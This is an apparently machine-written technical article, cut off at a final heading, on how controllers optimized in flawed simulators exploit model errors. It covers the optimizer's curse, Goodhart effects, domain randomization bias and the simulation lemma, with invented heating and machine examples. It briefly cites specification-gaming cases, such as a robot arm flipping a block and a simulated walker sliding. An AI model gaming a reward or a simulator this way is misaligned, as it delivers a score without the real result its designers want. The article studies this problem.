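# How optimized controllers exploit errors in the simulators that train and test them

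## Controllers, simulators and what counts as exploiting an error

Engineers often tune the controller of a robot, a heating system or a wind farm in a computer model of the machine before connecting it to the real one. The tuning program tries many controllers and keeps the one that scores best in the model. If a mistake in the model raises scores, the winner may owe part of its lead to that mistake, and it loses that part on the real machine. This is simulator exploitation. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, traces the concern to a 1992 paper by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who warned of controllers that overfit to effects found only in simulation. The closely related phrase "model exploitation" came into regular use around 2018 and 2019, according to the theoretical paper *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026).

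### Two ways of using a simulator

A controller, which roboticists usually call a policy, is a rule that turns measurements of a system into actions on it. A thermostat is a simple example. A simulator is a model that computes how the system responds to actions. Engineers write some simulators by hand from the laws of physics and learn others from recorded data, usually with a neural network. A learned simulator is also called a world model. A digital twin is a simulator built to match one particular installation. The National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024) also requires that measurements from the installation keep updating the model and that the model inform decisions about the installation.

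Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a controller by trial and error. At each step, the current controller reads the state of the system and picks an action, and a formula assigns the outcome a numerical reward. Over many runs, the learning program adjusts the controller to favor actions that led to a high total reward. The simulator stands in for the system during training, and the finished controller can then run without the simulator.

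Model-predictive control (MPC) continues to use the simulator during operation. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an MPC controller in an occupied house in Indiana. Every hour, it took the indoor temperature and the weather forecast, computed the best heating plan for the next 24 hours in a small thermal model, applied the first step and discarded the rest. MPC overlaps with reinforcement learning (RL). The RL controller that the team tried in the same house also planned ahead in a thermal model, which it revised as it ran.

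Both methods maximize a total, the return (MPC is usually written as minimizing a cost, which comes to the same thing). For a controller π,

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over chance events. Computed with the simulator's responses this is the simulated return, J_sim(π); with the physical system's responses it is the real return, J_real(π). The sim-to-real gap is the difference, G(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π), whatever its cause. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, take its absolute value, which is reasonable if the aim is an accurate forecast. For exploitation the sign matters, because a search for high scores favours errors that raise them.

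### Why physical trials cannot replace the simulator

Training a controller on a real robot is slow. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets* (2016), a robot arm's task took on the order of 50 million steps to learn. A computing cluster simulated them in 24 hours, but the real arm would have needed 53 days without a break. Testing finished controllers on a robot is slow too. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) puts one set of navigation trials at 40.5 hours on the robot and under a minute in simulation.

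A controller that learns by trial and error on real equipment makes mistakes there. In a building, these mistakes waste energy, make occupants uncomfortable and wear out the equipment. On the second day of an RL trial by Mulayim and colleagues, occupants complained about the cold. The team found only 43 days of earlier published RL tests in homes, in total across all studies. A robot with an unstable controller can injure someone. Researchers therefore still use simulators, even though the simulators have errors.

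### Where the errors come from

Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, splits a model's total error roughly into three parts:

e_total ≈ e_structural + e_parameter + e_numerical

A parameter error is a wrong value in a correct equation, such as a friction coefficient set too low. A numerical error comes from approximations in the computation. For example, a simulator advances time in small steps, although real motion is continuous, and the small discrepancies add up over a long run. A structural error is a mistake in the form of the model, such as a missing physical effect, that no parameter setting can correct. Many robot simulators, for instance, leave out the drop in battery voltage under load, which reduces motor torque during fast movements.

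Calibration can hide structural errors. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the example of a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, and the true efficiency β is 0.65, but the real machine loses some work to friction, and loses more at high effort. Fitting the straight line to measurements at efforts between 2 and 6 gives an estimate of β that settles at 0.529, while efforts between 0.1 and 2 give one that settles at 0.605. More data makes the wrong value look more certain. Smyl warns more generally that measurements often cannot show which kind of error is present.

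Another weakness of learned simulators is thin data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examines a published world model of a four-legged robot and the one recording its developers released. The recording contains 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground and no falls. A network trained on it has no examples of falling to learn from, so the simulator may not penalize a controller that would topple the robot. Singh also trained many simulators from scratch. Every controller from these simulators that was tested in a separate physics model made the robot fall or left it standing still.

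### Three causes of disappointment

A controller can do worse than its simulated score without having exploited any error in the simulator. The most common reason is ordinary loss of accuracy on transfer. Muratore and colleagues note that if the simulator understates friction, the motor commands may be too weak to get the robot moving. In the Indiana house, the thermostat accepted only half-degree settings, and its sensor was in a different place from the sensor that supplied the model's temperature. Such mismatches hamper both good and bad controllers.

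The second cause is a badly specified reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (Schilt, Meister and Schuetz, 2026) shows a more typical case. It compared two MPC controllers on a virtual house for six days, one built to minimize heating power and the other to track the desired temperature. The power-minimizing controller used more heat, 603 kWh against 590. The likely reason is that its objective squared the power at each step, a fault that a perfect simulator would not have fixed. Under that objective, ten kilowatts for one hour adds 100 units and five kilowatts for two hours adds only 50, although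 both deliver 10 kWh. The controller therefore spread its heating out and kept the house slightly warmer on average.

Simulator exploitation is the part of a controller's simulated advantage that exists only because the simulator is wrong. An advantage needs something to compare with, so take a baseline controller π₀, perhaps the one already in service. Then

exploited part = [J_sim(π) − J_sim(π₀)] − [J_real(π) − J_real(π₀)] = G(π) − G(π₀)

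Any loss that both controllers suffer equally cancels out. What remains is the extra credit that the simulator's errors gave to the new one.

Krakovna and colleagues draw the line differently, counting simulator bugs as a class of specification gaming. They cite a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Their grouping is reasonable because the simulator is part of how the designer poses the task, but fixing a simulator bug takes better physics rather than a new reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses a stricter definition, under which a model is exploitable only if it ranks some pair of controllers in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that if controllers can vary continuously, then, trivial cases aside, such a pair exists for any model that does not rank all controllers correctly. The proof covers systems with finitely many states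 and actions, and it does not show that a search will end on the controller that is worse in reality.

### A test, and an invented example

The definition suggests testing for exploitation by correcting the suspected error in the simulator and rerunning the unchanged controller alongside the baseline. If the controller loses its lead, it was exploiting the error; if it keeps the lead, the error was not the cause. Retuning the controller before the second run would invalidate the test, because the search would then produce a different controller. *Sim2Real Predictivity* contains a check of this kind. The simulator had let robots slide along obstacles they hit, and scores dropped when sliding was turned off. The test requires somebody to suspect the error first, and the corrected simulator may still have other errors.

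Suppose a village hall stands unheated at 5 °C, the temperature outdoors, and has to be at 20 °C when an event begins. The heater delivers at most 10 kW. The simulator treats the hall as one body of air and furniture at temperature T:

C dT/dt = Q − H(T − T_out)

Q is the heater's power, C = 0.5 kWh per degree is the heat the air and furniture store, and H = 0.2 kW per degree is the loss to the outdoors. Schilt and colleagues' controllers used a one-body model of this form, though they fitted C to data from a more detailed building model, which lets it absorb some of the walls' effect. In the invented hall the walls are simply missing. The corrected simulator adds them as a second body at temperature T_w:

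C dT/dt = Q − H(T − T_out) − K(T − T_w)

C_w dT_w/dt = K(T − T_w)

with K = 0.4 kW per degree and C_w = 10 kWh per degree. *Simulation Studies on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Control with Human Interaction* (2021) models a room in the same two parts, air and thermal mass. Finer models exist: *Distributed Model Predictive Control for Energy and Comfort Optimization in Large Buildings* (2026) spends nine equations on a single zone with four walls.

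A controller here is just a time to start the heater. The heater then runs at full power until the hall reaches 20 °C and holds it there. The score drops by one point for each kilowatt-hour used before the event and by ten points for each degree the hall is below 20 °C at the opening.

| Heater starts | Score without walls | Score with walls |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours before (baseline) | −15 | −28 |
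| 2 hours before | −12 | −20 |
| 54 minutes before | −9 | −49 |

In the flawed simulator, the best time to start the heater is 54 minutes before the doors open, and the air reaches 20 °C just as they do. When the same controller runs in a simulator that includes the walls, the hall is only at 16 °C by then, because the cold masonry has absorbed much of the heat. The controller goes from six points ahead of the baseline to 21 points behind it. The baseline also loses 13 points to the correction, which is ordinary loss of accuracy. Replanning as MPC does would not solve the problem. The measurements would show the hall lagging behind the plan, but the heater would already be at its limit.

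The error is structural. Doubling C in the flawed simulator corrects the warm-up time to about 1.8 hours, but the simulator still gives 3 kW as the power needed to hold 20 °C. With the walls included, the power needed is more than 8 kW.

The program compared scores and returned the highest, with no knowledge of the walls or wish to cheat. Sorting a random list of starting times by simulated score would have put much the same late start on top. Aljalbout and colleagues use a stronger verb, writing of policies "abusing" modelling inaccuracies, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the learning algorithm as "inevitably" discovering the tiniest of them. These verbs are harmless as shorthand for selection, but "inevitably" is a claim about how often this happens and needs evidence.

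### When searching harder does harm

The table also shows why a score lower than predicted is not enough to condemn the method. When the start moved from three hours to two, the flawed simulator predicted a gain of three points, and the score with the walls included rose by eight. When the start moved from two hours to 54 minutes, the flawed simulator predicted another three-point gain, but the score with the walls included fell by 29. Optimizing in the flawed simulator helped at first, then made the result much worse. The question is therefore when searching harder in a flawed model makes the real result worse, not just less good than predicted.

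A widening gap between success rates in two simulators does not show whether a controller is exploiting an error. *Rethinking Sim2Real* (2022) trained navigation controllers for three robots in one simulator and tested them in another, and the difference in success rate grew with further training in all cases but one. But the gap can widen while a controller improves in both simulators, for example if its success rate rises from 70 to 95 per cent in the first and from 60 to 70 per cent in the second.

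The closest theory is about faulty rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) found that optimizing an imperfect reward often helps up to a critical point and lowers true performance beyond it. That result does not automatically carry over to faulty simulators, because the return is a linear function of the rewards but not of the simulator's dynamics. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), drawing on work by El-Mhamdi and others, gives a more general condition. It splits each candidate's score into a true value and an error, and the effect of searching harder depends on which of the two more often takes extreme values. If it is the true value, the top scorers are mostly good and harder search keeps helping. As extreme errors become more common, harder search first stops helping and can then do harm, though the proofs cover only particular families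 of distributions. The paper argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because the true goal is hard to write down. For a physical controller, a trial on the machine can at least measure the true return.

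## Why the best-scoring controller is overestimated

Even when a simulator has no overall bias, the controller that scores best in it tends to perform worse than its score predicts. Suppose the simulator's errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Each controller's score is then right on average, but the highest of many scores was probably raised by an error. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), where they studied it for analysts who rank projects by estimated value.

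Their simplest case has three options, each with a true value of zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and picks the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. With ten options it is 1.54, and it keeps growing more and more slowly as options are added.

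The effect weakens when the options differ in true value, because the analyst then picks the best one more often. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised almost every number in the column, but Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints the old ones.

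### The general inequality

The result does not depend on normal errors. Let μ₁, …, μₙ be the real returns of n controllers and V₁, …, Vₙ their simulated scores, with each score unbiased, so that E[Vᵢ] = μᵢ. Call the winner in simulation w and the truly best controller b. Then

V_w − μ_w ≥ V_w − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because μ_b is at least as large as μ_w, and the second because V_w is at least as large as V_b. The right-hand side averages to zero over the simulator's errors, because b depends only on the real returns, not on the errors as w does, and b's score is unbiased. Hence E[V_w − μ_w] ≥ 0. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives this proof and adds that the average is strictly positive whenever the search might pick the wrong controller.

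This is the mildest form of simulator exploitation. A baseline controller chosen in advance has an expected sim-to-real gap of zero here, so the winner's expected drop in performance from simulation to reality equals the part of its lead over the baseline that is expected to come from exploiting simulator errors.

Errors that all controllers share do not distort the choice. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst then picks an overestimated option. If the errors are always the same, the chance is 50 per cent and the selected estimate is right on average. The errors of controllers in a simulator are usually somewhere between these two cases. A thousand slight variants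 of one heating schedule have similar errors because they pass through similar temperatures, so picking the best-scoring one leads to less overestimation than picking from a thousand unrelated schedules.

### A search through a thousand controllers

With normal distributions the size of the effect can be worked out exactly. Suppose N controllers have real returns that vary around an average M with standard deviation τ, and the simulator adds to each an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The scores then have standard deviation √(τ² + σ²). Write m_N for the expected highest of N standard normal numbers, which is 0.85 for N = 3 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. On average the winner's score is above M by

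simulated lead = √(τ² + σ²) · m_N

Part of this lead is real. For normal variables, the expected real return of a controller with score V is

E[μ | V] = M + k(V − M), with k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

so k, the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences, is also the share of the lead that survives. Multiplying it out gives

real lead = τ² / √(τ² + σ²) · m_N

disappointment = σ² / √(τ² + σ²) · m_N

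With τ = σ = 5 and N = 1,000, the winner scores about 23 points above average in simulation but only about 11.5 above average on the real system, so half its simulated lead was error. The truly best controller in the batch is about 16 points above average, so the search still achieves about 70 per cent of the gain that a perfect simulator would have given. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all the controllers, the simulator overestimates the winner's lead by only 3.6 points, and the real lead rises to 14.5.

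Under these assumptions, the best-scoring controller is the right one to choose. Because k is positive, the controller with the highest score also has the highest expected real return, and a larger search raises both. Andrew Gelman makes the same point about decision trees in his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), where he argues that the decisions are sound but the winning estimates shouldn't be taken at face value.

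This overestimate can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the current controller is of average quality and replacing it is worthwhile only for a gain of more than 15 points. A simulated lead of 23 points would seem to justify the change, but the real lead of 11.5 would not. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes finding the best option from estimating its value, and shows that the best statistical correction depends on which the decision-maker needs.

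### Shrinking the score

The formula for E[μ | V] also corrects the overestimate. Smith and Winkler recommend starting with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before the analysis, and using Bayes' rule to combine it with each estimate. They call this "disciplined skepticism". The resulting posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the estimate. In the example, using it halves every lead, so the winner's 23 points become 11.5 and the expected disappointment is zero.

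The correction remains valid after selection because the posterior mean is already based on all the scores. It is the average real return of a controller with those scores, for every controller in the batch, including the one the search picks. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) checked this on 10,000 simulated experiments, looking only at those whose results passed a significance test. The raw estimates were too high, and the shrunken ones were right on average.

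When the errors differ in size, shrinking can also change which controller is chosen. Suppose one controller leads by 20 points with an error spread of 10, and another leads by 12 with an error spread of 2. With τ = 5, the first lead shrinks to 4 points and the second to about 10. The first controller might drive the machine in ways nobody has measured, and the second might stay close to normal operation.

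τ and σ are hard to know. If the engineer believes that τ is 10 when it is really 5, the winner's lead shrinks only to 18 points, and most of the overestimate that matters remains. Repeated runs in the same simulator cannot reveal σ, because they average out the luck of individual runs, such as a favourable sequence of simulated gusts, but not errors that are the same in every run, such as a wrong friction coefficient. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes another remedy, which is to choose the winner with one set of estimates and judge it with a second, independent set. For simulator error, the second set has to come from the machine itself or from a model that does not share the simulator's mistakes.

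### When high scores stop meaning much

The calculation so far is an example of what Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call the regressional Goodhart effect. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In the regressional case, this happens because selecting for a high measure also selects for noise. They also describe an extremal effect, in which selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds, possibly because the relation was a simplification that was accurate only over the range where it was observed. O'Hagan's machine shows the extremal effect because it loses more work to friction at high effort. A straight line fitted at low effort overstates the output at high effort, which is where a search for maximum output leads.

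*Embedded Agency* (2019) rates the regressional effect the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule can correct for it, and compares the extremal effect to extrapolation. That comparison fits simulators well. An engineer can estimate k by running some ordinary controllers both in simulation and on the machine, but the estimate provides little information about a controller unlike any of them.

This example uses the earlier batch with τ = σ = 5, but now one controller in a thousand, regardless of its quality, also triggers a simulator fault that adds 100 points to its score. The table gives the winner's expected lead over the average real return.

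| Controllers tried | Simulated lead, normal errors | Real lead, normal errors | Simulated lead, with the fault | Real lead, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.9 | 5.4 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 22.9 | 11.5 | 72.9 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 27.2 | 13.6 | 110.6 | 5.3 |

With the fault present, searching through 1,000 controllers instead of 100 lowers the winner's real lead over the average controller from 8.0 to 4.8 points. The larger batch will probably contain a controller that triggers the fault, and that controller wins however well or badly it runs the machine. In a batch of 10,000, about ten controllers trigger the fault and the search can again choose among them, so the lead recovers slightly. If the controllers that trigger the fault score 30 points below average on the machine, the winner out of 1,000 is on average 14 points worse than average.

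The fault is easy to overlook. Across randomly chosen controllers it lowers the correlation between simulated and real return only from 0.71 to 0.65.

### Heavy tails

In the invented case the fault has a fixed size, so a large enough search gets past it. Heavy-tailed errors have no such limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally

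e^{tx} · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

How strongly a high score indicates a good controller depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose one controller is truly 10 points better than another. If errors are normal with standard deviation 5, the better controller is about 700 times as likely as the weaker one to score at least 20 points above the weaker one's real return, and about 80 million times as likely to score at least 50 above it, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. If errors instead have a heavy tail, with the chance of an error above x falling as x^−2.5, the two ratios are 5.7 and 1.7. At 1,000 points above, the ratio is 1.03, and the score hardly distinguishes the two controllers.

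*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the limiting cases. The paper is about reward scores for training language models, but its theorems apply to any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is heavy (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and the true value's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value of the options that score above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so selection gains nothing in the limit. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

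Engineers never search infinitely hard, so what happens before the limit is more useful to them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, plotted the expected true value of the selected options as selection tightened, for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors with a power-law tail. Although the errors' spread was only 1/256 of the true values' spread, the expected true value rose at first, then dropped sharply and ended at the average of all the options. Their rule of thumb, drawn from such cases, is that with a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value, picking more selectively than the top 14 per cent may be counterproductive, and that picking the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

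The rule is too pessimistic as general advice. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the true values a power-law tail as well, selection did harm only when it was far stricter. When the true values had a thicker tail than the errors, the score remained an excellent guide to the true value. For physical controllers, though, it is plausible that the errors have the thicker tail. Real returns usually have a ceiling, since a heating bill cannot fall below zero, while a fault in a simulator can create energy from nothing.

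Ordinary samples rarely reach the tail of a simulator's errors, which makes the tail both dangerous and hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem when they studied reward scores. The scores of 16,000 sampled model outputs looked roughly normal, but sampling is inefficient at the extremes, so they also ran an optimizer to look for high-scoring inputs. It found no sign of a heavy tail either. Testing a simulator only on randomly chosen controllers leaves out this search for extremes.

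### Errors that depend on the controller

These theorems mostly assume that a controller's error is unrelated to its quality. In a simulator the two are often linked, because violent or unusual behaviour can be both bad for the machine and hard to model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which every option's error averages zero and has the same variance, but worse options have errors with thicker tails. Stricter selection then lowers the expected true value of the chosen option without limit.

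They also give a small numerical example that amounts to a simulator with one wrong parameter. A recommendation algorithm adjusts its suggestions by a step size, and the user's taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has shown before. The model of the user gives the original taste a weight of 50 against this drift, when the correct weight is 5. Out of 100,000 random step sizes, the best one for the real user produces a satisfaction of 56,539. The one that scores best in the faulty model scores 61,099 there but produces a satisfaction of only 986 for the real user. Across all the step sizes, the correlation between score and true satisfaction is 0.8.

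Even normal errors are not harmless if they depend on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the true value (variance a) and the error (variance b) have a covariance c. Each point of simulated lead is then worth, on average,

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

real points. They conclude that harder selection keeps helping, but they assume that the true values vary more than the errors, which forces this ratio to be positive. Drop that assumption and it can turn negative. With a spread of 5 in real returns, a spread of 10 in the errors and a correlation of −0.8 between them, every simulated point gained costs a third of a real point. What protects the winner is a positive link between score and real return, and normal errors alone do not guarantee one.

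### Training on many versions of the simulator

Engineers rarely know a machine's friction or mass exactly, so some use domain randomization, which means training a controller across many versions of the simulator with different physical parameters. In *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) analyzed how this affects the overestimate, and they later tested the resulting method on two laboratory balancing rigs.

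Let J(π, ξ) be the return of controller π in the version with parameters ξ, and J(π) its average over the whole distribution of versions. Training uses only n randomly drawn versions, and so maximizes

Ĵₙ(π) = [J(π, ξ₁) + … + J(π, ξₙ)] / n

The simulation optimization bias is the expected excess of the best score in training over the best average return attainable:

bₙ = E[ max_π Ĵₙ(π) ] − max_π J(π) ≥ 0

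The inequality is an instance of Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. More directly, the highest score in any draw of versions is at least the score of any controller named in advance, so the average of the highest score over draws is at least J(π) for every π, including the best one.

Suppose the floor under a robot is equally likely to be slippery or rough. Controller A scores 10 on a slippery floor and 0 on a rough one, B does the reverse, and C scores 6 on both. C is the best on average, with 6 against 5 for A and B. If training uses one version of the simulator, with its floor chosen at random, the best score is always 10, from A or B, which is a bias of 4 over C's average. With two versions, half the time one floor is slippery and the other is rough, and C has the best score, 6. Otherwise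 A or B scores 10, so the expected best score is 8. It falls to 7.25 with four versions and about 6.5 with ten.

The bias never grows as versions are added, and the proof follows the same pattern. With two versions,

max_π ½[J(π, ξ₁) + J(π, ξ₂)] ≤ ½[max_π J(π, ξ₁) + max_π J(π, ξ₂)]

because on the left one controller has to serve both versions, whereas on the right each version gets its own specialist. The general step from n to n + 1 writes the average over n + 1 versions as the average of the n + 1 averages that leave one version out, and applies the same inequality. In an example of their own, Muratore and colleagues set a catapult's spring to keep the shot low without knowing whether it stands on Mars or Venus. After 30 random draws of the planet, a bias of about 0.9 metres remained.

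This bias is smaller than the disappointment. With a single version, the search for a robot controller ends on A or B, which scores 10 in that version but averages 5, so the disappointment is 5 points. The bias accounts for four of these points, and the fifth comes from missing C, which averages one point more than A or B.

### What the proof takes for granted

More versions bring Ĵₙ(π) closer to J(π), the average over the simulator's versions, but they don't bring J(π) closer to J_real(π). The proof treats J(π) and J_real(π) as the same, in effect assuming that the real machine is one more draw from the distribution that produced the versions. Muratore and colleagues state this assumption. Their method stops training once an estimated bound on the remaining shortfall is small enough, and the bound applies to a new system "sampled from the same distribution".

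The assumption fails when the simulator has a structural error. Suppose the real floor is also uneven, which no version of the simulator includes, and C scores only 2 on it. As the number of versions grows, the expected best score approaches 6 and the bias approaches zero, but C's real score is still 4 points lower.

A simulator of the village hall that leaves out the walls gives a more physical test. If we randomly vary its heat capacity C and heat loss H by up to a quarter in either direction, even the slowest version reaches 20 °C in about 70 minutes. With the walls included, the hall takes about 110 minutes. A controller that starts the heater early enough for every one of these versions therefore still starts it far too late for the hall with its walls.

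A wide enough range can compensate for a structural error by accident. With H at three times its proper value, the wall-less hall takes 1.9 hours to warm up. The higher H imitates the effect of walls at outdoor temperature, which draw heat from the air much as a leakier building would, but this works only while the walls stay cold. After three days of steady heating, the real hall needs about 3.3 kW to hold 20 °C, while the version with the tripled H still needs 9 kW.

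## How planning over many steps finds and multiplies errors

The calculations above gave each controller one score with one error. A controller that acts over many steps also determines which states the machine passes through, and so which of the simulator's errors affect its score. The simulator's accuracy on old recordings is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy under a newly optimized controller, which may take the machine into states that rarely appear in the recordings.

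### One wrong transition

Suppose a machine can run at normal speed, which earns 0.6 points per step, or at full speed, which earns 1. At full speed, the real machine has a 1 per cent chance of breaking down at each step, after which it earns nothing. The simulator leaves out breakdowns but is otherwise correct. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a steady reward of r per step gives a return of r/(1 − γ) = 100r.

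| Controller | Simulated return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal speed (baseline) | 60 | 60 |
| Full speed on a random half of the steps | 80 | 53.5 |
| Always full speed | 100 | 50.3 |

The machine must survive each step to earn the next reward, and it does so with probability 0.99. Each step therefore multiplies future rewards by 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, which gives the last figure, 1/(1 − 0.9801) = 50.3. The optimized controller leads the baseline by 40 points in simulation but trails it by almost 10 in reality.

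Suppose the old operators used full speed on one step in a hundred. Averaged over their log, the simulator assigns only one ten-thousandth of the probability to the wrong next states. The optimized controller uses full speed at every step, so the error at each step is a hundred times that average. The log might not reveal the fault, because 10,000 steps would include only about 100 at full speed, and there is a 37 per cent chance that none of those ended in a breakdown.

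Every extra step at full speed raises the simulated score, so an algorithm that follows such improvements ends up at full speed all the time. The search can therefore reach a bad result without the lucky error that was needed in the previous section.

The effect of the simulator's error also depends on how far ahead the controller plans. If γ is 0.9, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count. Full speed then has a real return of 9.2 and normal speed has 6, so the controller that is best in the flawed simulator is also best in reality. Normal speed has the higher real return only when γ exceeds about 0.985. The simulator's error is the same in both cases, but a breakdown reduces the return more when later rewards count for more.

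### The simulation lemma

A standard theorem, the simulation lemma, limits how far apart the simulated and real returns of one controller can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration, published in 2002. It measures the simulator's one-step error by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For the machine at full speed the distance is 0.01. If it is at most ε for every state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and R, then

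|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²

To derive this, imagine hybrid runs in which the real machine produces the first t transitions and the simulator produces the rest. With t = 0 the expected return is J_sim, and as t grows it approaches J_real. Raising t by one replaces a single simulated transition with a real one. Write V̂(s) for the return that the simulator predicts from state s onwards. The replacement lowers the expected return by

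γᵗ⁺¹ · E[e(sₜ, aₜ)], where e(s, a) = E_sim[V̂(s′)] − E_real[V̂(s′)]

and s′ is the next state. Since V̂ lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), moving a share ε of the probability changes its average by at most εR/(1 − γ). The weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying the two gives the bound.

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) therefore counts the steps at which an error can occur, and the other counts the future reward that each error can affect. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 99 points. Returns can only lie between 0 and 100, so the bound guarantees almost nothing for a simulator that is 99 per cent right at every step. Lowering γ to 0.9 reduces the bound to 0.9 points out of a possible 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this quadratic growth as the reason some methods run a learned simulator for fewer than ten steps at a time. Errors in the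 predicted reward have a smaller effect because they are multiplied by only one factor of 1/(1 − γ).

A controller optimized in an inaccurate simulator can perform worse than the truly best controller by up to twice the bound. Lobel and Parr show this by splitting the loss into the amount by which the simulator underestimates the best controller and the amount by which it overestimates the chosen one. In the machine example, the simulator values normal speed correctly, so the whole loss comes from overestimating full speed.

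### Why most gaps are smaller

The classical bound counts some errors twice. It charges a fresh ε at every step, as if a run that had already gone wrong could go wrong again. Lobel and Parr instead track the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. With correct rewards, their bound is

R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For the same numbers, this bound is 49.7 points instead of 99. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because some systems reach it exactly, including the machine at full speed, which has a simulated return of 100 and a real return of 50.3.

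In the example, each error turns the best possible future into the worst one, and nothing can repair it. Few machines behave this way. A typical error puts a robot's arm a fraction of a millimetre from its true position, and the controller corrects it at the next step. Total variation is a poor measure of such small errors, because two deterministic predictions that differ even slightly have a distance of 1, the maximum.

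The Wasserstein distance suits them better. It is the smallest average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so for two definite predictions it is the distance between them. If the simulator's one-step error, measured this way, is at most w, and the predicted return changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states, the gap is at most γLw/(1 − γ).

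L depends on whether the controller shrinks or amplifies small deviations. Suppose the reward drops by one point per millimetre of deviation, and the simulator is off by 0.01 mm at each step. If the controlled machine halves every deviation at each step, the errors never add up to more than 0.02 mm, and the gap is at most about 2 points out of 100. If deviations instead grow by 10 per cent per step, a single error of 0.01 mm grows to more than a millimetre within 50 steps.

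The gap is a sum of errors, so errors of opposite sign cancel. This shrinks the gap more for an ordinary controller than for one selected for its high score.

### Accuracy where the controller goes

The derivation of the lemma uses only the error at states and actions that the controller visits, so an average error can replace the worst-case ε. The average is taken over the controller's state-action distribution, which records how often it visits each combination. Swapping the roles of machine and simulator in the hybrid runs shows that the distribution in the simulator also works. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) states the lemma in that form. This form is practical because engineers can see where a controller goes in simulation before they connect it to the machine.

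They usually know the average error on their recordings. Let κ be the largest ratio between how often the new controller visits a combination and how often the recordings contain it. The average error under the new controller is then at most κ times the average error on the recordings. In the machine example κ is 100, so an average error of 0.0001 on the recordings could be as high as 0.01 under the new controller. If the old operators had never used full speed, κ would be infinite and the recordings would put no limit on the error.

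Better coverage only partly solves the problem. In *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) describe an "objective mismatch" in which engineers fit simulators to predict well, then use them to find controllers that earn high rewards. A simulator with limited capacity may use much of it to model details that don't affect the reward. Anand and colleagues propose adjusting the simulator's parameters based on how well the resulting controller performs on the real system, even if this makes the simulator's predictions less accurate. They have tried this only on simple simulated examples.

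### A game against the most damaging controller

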